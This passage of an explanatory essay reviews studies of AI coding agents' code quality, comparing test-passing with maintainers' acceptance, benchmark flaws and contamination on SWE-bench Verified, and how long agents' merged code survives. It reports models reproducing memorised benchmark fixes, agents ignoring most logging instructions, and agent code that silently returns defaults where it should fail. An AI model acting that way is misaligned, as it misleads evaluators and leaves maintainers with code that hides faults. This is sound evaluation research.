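If maintainers accept 34 per cent of a model's changes, its adjusted acceptance rate is 50 per cent. All the human changes pass the benchmark's tests, so the test results need no adjustment. METR reports the average gap between the two standards with and without the adjustment, and the other figures in this table are derived from those gaps.

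| | Passed the tests | Accepted by maintainers | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unadjusted | about 58% | about 23% | 34.9 points |
| Adjusted for the human baseline | about 58% | about 33% | 24.2 points |

METR concludes that maintainers would reject roughly half of the changes that pass the tests, even after the adjustment. The averages in the table give a figure closer to 42 per cent. The gap between test results and maintainers' decisions appeared in all three projects, at 18.3 percentage points for scikit-learn, 23.3 for Sphinx and 43.1 for pytest.

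METR's margin of error does not include the uncertainty in the baseline, which rests on only 47 changes. The true baseline could plausibly be between about 54 and 80 per cent, which would put the adjusted gap between roughly 15 and 29 points. Chance variation in the baseline is therefore unlikely to explain the whole gap.

Maintainers sorted their rejections into three main kinds. Some changes failed at their core function, because they didn't fix the reported problem or contained a bug. Others fixed the problem but broke other code. Others worked but were poorly written, for example because they were verbose or ignored the project's conventions. In the trade publication LeadDev, Simon Ritter of the Java company Azul notes that damage to other code was rarely the reason for rejection.

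The mix of problems varied by model. Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed many more tests than its predecessor, but maintainers also found more core failures that the tests had missed. With Claude Opus 4, many attempts that would previously have failed the tests now passed and fell short only on quality. Claude Sonnet 4.5 mostly improved on quality. GPT-5 was substantially weaker on quality than the Anthropic models. Some of the gap therefore comes from incorrect code, not differences in taste.

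Each model had only one attempt per task, which put it at a disadvantage because a human contributor normally revises a change after a reviewer's comments. METR therefore does not claim that the models were incapable of satisfying maintainers. But METR also made the comparison easier for the models by telling the maintainers to ignore missing tests, because nobody had prompted the agents to write proper ones. METR's *Research Update* (2025), an earlier review by its own staff, had counted inadequate tests and documentation as failures. The maintainers also worked without the automatic checks that normally run on a pull request. The human fixes for these tasks changed only about 17 lines on average, so the results may not carry over to large features.

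### Whose standard the maintainers applied

The maintainers rejected 15 changes that their own projects had accepted. Different people may have reviewed those changes originally, and a project's conventions can change. The original reviewers had also seen the discussion around each change and the results of the automatic checks. METR paid a bonus for reviews that other maintainers rated highly, which could have encouraged the maintainers to look for faults.

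The maintainers' other ratings suggest that most of these disagreements were about finishing touches. On average, they judged the human changes to be 90 per cent of the way to something they would merge, and they rated about 85 per cent of the changes at least 80 per cent of the way there. When METR counted any rating of 80 per cent or more as a pass, the models still did much worse with maintainers than with the tests, so strictness over the last details can't explain the whole gap.

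What maintainers want therefore varies a good deal, even within three projects with long-established conventions. This affects the training data that Liu and colleagues and Paul and colleagues built from project histories, where the later version of the code counts as the better one. A change can improve on the code it replaced even if a second maintainer would send it back, so it doesn't follow that a third of those labels are wrong. But a merge records the decision of particular people at a particular time, and a reward model that learns from merges will learn those people's habits along with the project's lasting standards.

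### Why OpenAI dropped the benchmark

METR published in March 2026, a few weeks after OpenAI had stopped reporting results on the benchmark. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) gives two reasons for stopping, faulty tests and contamination. Of the 138 tasks in its audit, 35.5 per cent had tests that required particular implementation details, and 18.8 per cent had tests that checked for extra features. One task was to make a diagram tool read type hints, but the tests imported a function called get_annotation, so a correct solution that gave the function another name would fail immediately.

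Contamination means that models saw the tasks or their solutions during training. OpenAI found that every leading model it tested could reproduce the original human fix, or details of the task's wording, for at least some tasks. GPT-5.2 wrote out the exact fix for one task when given a fragment of its description.

METR counted every change that failed the tests as one that maintainers would reject, so overly strict tests could make the gap it reported too large. It checked this on a small sample covering 27 tasks, found one where the tests had rejected a valid change, and got similar results after correcting for that rate. Contamination could make the gap too small, because a model that has memorized the human fix may produce code closer to what the project merged.

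OpenAI recommended SWE-Bench Pro as a replacement but later retracted the advice after auditing that benchmark too. OpenAI reports that engineers in the second audit thought 9.4 per cent of the tasks had tests too weak to catch incomplete work, while a review led by AI agents put the figure at 4.1 per cent.

### Newer models

Nobody seems to have repeated METR's blind review with 2026 models. *Are LLMs not getting better?*, a re-analysis of METR's data on the forum LessWrong, argued that merge rates had been flat for over a year. But the data cover only five models, a thin basis for a trend, and METR calls its evidence on the rate of improvement weak.

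The closest work to a follow-up comes from Cognition, which makes the coding agent Devin. *Introducing FrontierCode* (Lu, Pan and colleagues, 2026) describes 150 tasks built with maintainers of 36 open-source projects, who spent more than 40 hours on each task. The maintainers listed the conditions a change must meet before they would merge it, and a change that fails any of them scores zero. Otherwise its score depends on a weighted rubric that includes style and readability. Where the criteria require tests, those tests must also fail on the original, faulty code, which catches tests that would pass whatever the change did. In June 2026 the best model, Claude Opus 4.8, scored 51.8 per cent on the full set and 13.4 per cent on the 50 hardest tasks.

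In one example, every warning message in a C++ project is supposed to go through a new function, LOG_WARNING. Claude Opus 4.8 used it for the first line of a long message, then sent the remaining lines straight to the error output. The user sees the right text either way, but the maintainer gave the split as a reason to reject the change, because anyone who later altered LOG_WARNING would alter only the first line of the message. That is a reasonable point about maintainability, and no ordinary test would detect the problem. But given METR's 68 per cent figure, another maintainer of the same project might have merged the code with a comment.

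The data company Snorkel AI runs another benchmark, Senior SWE-Bench, that grades taste as well as function. Snorkel AI (2026) reports that in July 2026 Claude Fable 5, Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol each solved 33 tasks tastefully, or 34.7 per cent. Between them, the models solved 55 different tasks this way, but only 13 were common to all three. Vals AI, an evaluation company, reports a score of about 97 per cent for Claude Opus 5 on SWE-bench Verified. The two benchmarks differ in difficulty as well as grading, so most of the gap may have nothing to do with taste.

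Maintainers' accounts from 2026 are mixed, though each may be right about its own project. In *What Maintaining SwiftTerm Taught Me About AI Contributions*, de Icaza (2026) estimates that AI plays some part in 80 per cent of the pull requests to SwiftTerm, a terminal library, and says that the fixes have gone from wrong or superficial to roughly right over the past year. In *Reviewing the AI PR Deluge, Late 2026*, Lamb (2026) reports that open pull requests to the database project Apache DataFusion reached 500 in October, and still sees a lot of AI code that is "correct" but solves the wrong problem or treats a symptom.

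### What developers say they had to fix

In *AI-Generated Code Issues* (November 2026), Tufano, Humbatova and colleagues catalogue complaints more systematically. They searched public GitHub activity from January 2022 to October 2025 for commit messages in which developers blamed an AI tool for a fault, such as "fixed bug introduced by Copilot". They read all 914 matches and kept 230, after excluding 485 that were about something else, 131 that were no longer available and 68 duplicates. They also read 299 shared ChatGPT conversations and interviewed 20 people who use AI coding tools.

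The result is a list of 87 types of issue. Functional errors made up 38.8 per cent of the instances and maintainability and readability 11.8 per cent, although 19 of the 20 interviewees mentioned the latter. These are the counts for the habits that developers argue about most:

| Type of issue | Commits | Conversations | Interviews |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missing handling of an unusual case | 13 | 25 | 6 |
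| Inadequate error handling or defensive checks | 12 | 1 | 0 |
| Duplicated or unneeded code | 7 | 9 | 10 |
| Unnecessary or outdated comments | 3 | 0 | 2 |
| Problems with tests, all types | 2 | 19 | 11 |

Developers reported missing checks far more often than needless ones. The list has no separate type for excessive defensive checks; the closest are "overengineered solution" and "duplicated/unneeded code". In a typical conversation, the program crashed because a field that should have held a list was missing, and ChatGPT added a check.

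This doesn't mean AI code usually has too few checks, because the search for commits required a word such as "bug" or "error", and the search for conversations required an apology. Those searches were more likely to find a missing check, which causes a crash that somebody fixes and blames on the tool, than a needless check or comment, which is mildly irritating and may stay in the file for years. The counts also don't give rates, because nobody knows how much sound AI code the same developers wrote, and there is no matching list for human code. When asked, 8 of the 20 interviewees thought many of the faults resembled those of human developers.

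Sorting the faults also involved judgement. Two researchers labelled each commit independently. When both assigned labels, they chose exactly the same set in 40 per cent of cases. Other colleagues then settled the differences.

The comments about tests came mostly from conversations and interviews. In commits and conversations, the most common fault was a test that expected the wrong result. Interviewees said AI tools saved them a lot of work on tests, but several found the tests naive or superficial. One said the tests got much worse as the code became more complex.

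### Duplication, comments and error handling

Some studies count features of AI-written and human-written code directly, and the clearest difference is duplication. *More Code, Less Reuse* (2026) scored how much new code repeats other code, and agents' changes averaged 0.287, compared with 0.153 for people's. Traditional measures, such as the number of lines added, differed little, although agents removed fewer lines on average (16.6, compared with 25.5 for people).

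In the same comparison, agents added an average of 16.5 lines of multi-line text strings, which Python programmers mostly use to document functions, and people added 15.8. By this measure, these agents did not document much more heavily than people. The measure excludes ordinary single-line comments, which are what annotators usually mean when they complain about over-commenting.

Agents' tests often don't run the error-handling code that agents write. *Test Coverage Analysis of Agentic Pull Requests* (2026) checked which newly added lines the tests ran. In Python, tests missed 81 per cent of the lines inside exception-handling blocks and 82 per cent of the statements that raise errors, compared with about two-thirds of other lines. The gap was wider in Java, where tests missed 86 per cent of the lines in exception-handling blocks and about a quarter of ordinary lines, but the 86 per cent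 figure is based on only 43 lines.

These figures cover only agents, and people may neglect error handling just as much. They still matter for the handler in version B of the mean function, because if no test runs the line that returns 0.0, neither the author nor the reviewer learns how it affects the greenhouse.

Agents are heavy-handed only some of the time. Logging, which records what a program does as it runs, is another habit that can look careful. *Do AI Coding Agents Log Like Humans?* (Ouatiti, Sayagh and colleagues, 2026) examined 4,550 agent pull requests and found that agents changed logging less often than people in 58.4 per cent of projects, but logged more densely when they did. Agents also failed to follow 67 per cent of the instructions that asked for logging, a much worse record than Gloaguen and colleagues found for instructions about tools. A project therefore can't assume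 that an agent will apply its written standards.

### What a merge records

A company could easily treat a merged pull request as a maintainer's approval and use it as a reward, but how much a merge proves depends on how closely anyone looked at the change. *Merged, Not Measured* (2026) measured 30 merged changes that agents had written to speed up a program. Nine brought no significant gain or made the program slower on its main task. In most cases, the tests that came with the change also passed on the original code, so they couldn't show that the change had fixed anything.

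Refactoring shows a similar pattern. In *Quality and Security Signals in AI-Generated Python Refactoring Pull Requests* (2026), projects merged 73.5 per cent of the agents' attempts to restructure code without changing its behaviour. Many of the merged changes introduced new warnings from Pylint, an automatic code checker, often while removing old ones. A maintainer can reasonably accept the new warnings in exchange, since many of Pylint's rules don't matter to most projects.

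*These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (2026) found that, among agents' pull requests that received a review, 57.6 per cent had reviews only from agents and 8.1 per cent only from people. The real share of human review is probably higher, because maintainers may read a change without leaving a comment. But a model that trains on recent merges could be learning partly from other models' judgments of good code, even if a maintainer merged the changes.

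### How long the code lasts

Several teams have studied what happens to agents' code after it is merged, which is harder to fake. *Code Change Characteristics and Description Alignment* (Pham and Ghaleb, 2026) compared about 33,600 pull requests by agents with 6,600 by people. *Who Finishes the Job?* (Barnett, 2026) looked for later pull requests that fixed a merged one. *Detecting AI Coding Agents in Open Source* (2026) counted how often projects undid a commit, and *To What Extent Does Agent-generated Code Require Maintenance?* (2026) counted later changes to new files.

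| Measure | Agents' code compared with people's | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Functions and classes that projects later removed | 7.3% against 4.1% | Pham and Ghaleb |
| Median time until that removal | 3 days against 34 | Pham and Ghaleb |
| Odds of a verified later fix | 1.62 times as high | Barnett |
| Commits that projects undid | 32% fewer, for Claude Code | *Detecting AI Coding Agents in Open Source* |
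| Later commits to a new file in its first month | About half as many | *To What Extent Does Agent-generated Code Require Maintenance?* |

The results that favour agents are as well supported as the ones that don't, but most of these measures are ambiguous. Claude Code's commits mentioned bug fixes 1.32 times as often as people's did, and a small fix may be less likely to need undoing than a new feature. A file with few later changes might be sound or just unused. Code that was quickly removed might have been bad, or the agent might still have been partway through its work.

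Rahman, Begoug and Shihab (2026), in *Revisiting the Survival of Agent-Attributed Code*, tested how much such verdicts depend on the method. They followed 854,139 lines from 2,802 merged pull requests and ran 88 defensible versions of the analysis. Code from developer-supervised agents, mostly GitHub Copilot, tended to stay unmodified longer than human code. The choice of method changed the size of that difference but almost never its direction.

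Rahman and colleagues also compared how soon developers modified human code and Devin's code, which was written with less supervision. After they allowed for lines in the same project changing together, only 3 of 22 analyses showed a difference, no more than when they shuffled the labels. When they treated every line as independent, 15 of the 22 showed developers modifying Devin's code sooner. But that method can count one decision thousands of times, because a single commit that deletes an old module can remove thousands of lines.

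For a similar reason, studies disagree on who does the repairs. Barnett found that the agent that wrote the merged code also wrote 69.6 per cent of the verified fixes to it. Rahman and colleagues counted every modification, not just fixes, and found that people made most of them. Ouatiti and colleagues found that people made 72.5 per cent of the later repairs to logging, usually without any comment in the review.

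Cursor uses the persistence of an agent's edits as one sign of success. These studies suggest that persistence is somewhat informative, but that a company could get quite different results depending on whether it counts lines, files or pull requests. Rewarding persistence would also reward code that developers leave alone because they are afraid to touch it.

### Asking someone else to change it

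An experiment can measure maintainability more directly by having someone new work on the code. Borg, Hewett and colleagues (2025) did this in *Echoes of AI* with 151 participants, 95 per cent of them professional developers. Some first added a feature to a Java web application, with or without an AI assistant. Each new participant then received one of these solutions at random and had to extend it without AI help.

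The second group took about as long whether or not the original developer had used AI, and the quality of their code, as scored by an automatic tool that checks for known structural problems, did not differ significantly. Scores may have been slightly better when a habitual AI user had written the original with AI. The original developers had finished their work faster with AI, by a median of 30.7 per cent.

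This experiment is the best evidence that AI help need not make code harder for other people to change. It took place in late 2024, when developers mostly used completion and chat and decided for themselves what to keep. They could reject a bad suggestion before it reached the next person, so the result doesn't settle what happens when an agent writes a whole change.

Patel, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *Is Agent Code Less Maintainable Than Human Code?*, tested agents' code but used agents as the later developers. They took repair tasks from four benchmarks and removed the bodies of the functions involved. An agent rewrote the bodies, and the researchers kept its version only if it passed the original functions' tests. The same model then attempted the repair task twice, starting once from its own code and once from the human code.

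Across 16 combinations of model and benchmark, agents did worse on agent-written code in 12, better in 3 and equally well in 1. The largest drop was 13.1 points, for the open model GLM 4.7 on SWE-Bench Pro. Claude 4.5 Sonnet did 6.2 points better on agent-written code on one benchmark, but the difference was a single task out of 16.

Patel and colleagues then looked at what distinguished cases where only one of the two attempts succeeded. Differences in how the agent's code and the human's validated input or handled errors helped predict which attempt failed, while differences in complexity or length did not. If the agent had changed the validation or error handling, the odds that the attempt on human code was the successful one were 1.83 times as high. An agent might add a check that raises an error for input the human version accepts, or quietly return a default where the human version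 would have stopped.

Version B of the mean function does both, since it checks types and returns 0.0 for an empty list. A later developer who expects an empty list to raise an error would build on a false assumption. An annotator who preferred version B for being careful would have favored the kind of difference that caused trouble in this experiment.

The finding needs some caution. An AI judge labelled the changes in behaviour, and it could trace the later failure to them in only about a fifth of the cases with such a change. The tests for the later task came from the original project, so an agent's error handling could fail them just because it differed from what the project expected, even if it was no worse. If the models had seen the human code and its eventual fix during training, as OpenAI found had happened with SWE-bench Verified, they would have had an advantage when starting from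 the human version. The models date from early 2026 or before, and no people took part in the later step.

### Why repositories can't reveal the cause

If an agent writes code that returns a default value whenever something goes wrong, it could have learned to do so from annotators' preferences, a test-based reward or the code it was originally trained on, and the lines in the repository would be identical in each case.

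These faults may have a cause other than training. In one conversation in Tufano and colleagues' collection, the model rebuilt a component that already existed elsewhere in the project, possibly because it had not seen the other file. Among the faults whose cause they could identify, the researchers attributed 116 to the model and 70 to the request, most often because the developer had left out a requirement.

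Comparing tools doesn't isolate the cause either. Copilot and Devin differ in their models, their built-in instructions, the tasks people give them and how closely anyone supervises the work. METR found that GPT-5 wrote lower-quality code than the Anthropic models on the same tasks, but neither OpenAI nor Anthropic publishes enough about its training to show whether human feedback caused the difference. Code in a repository has also already passed through a developer and usually a reviewer, who may have removed the patterns a researcher wants to count.

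Repositories can show which coding habits are worth tracing to their source, and error handling is a good candidate because it predicted later failures. Tracing it would require comparing one model before and after preference training, but none of these studies had access to intermediate versions of the commercial models whose code they counted.
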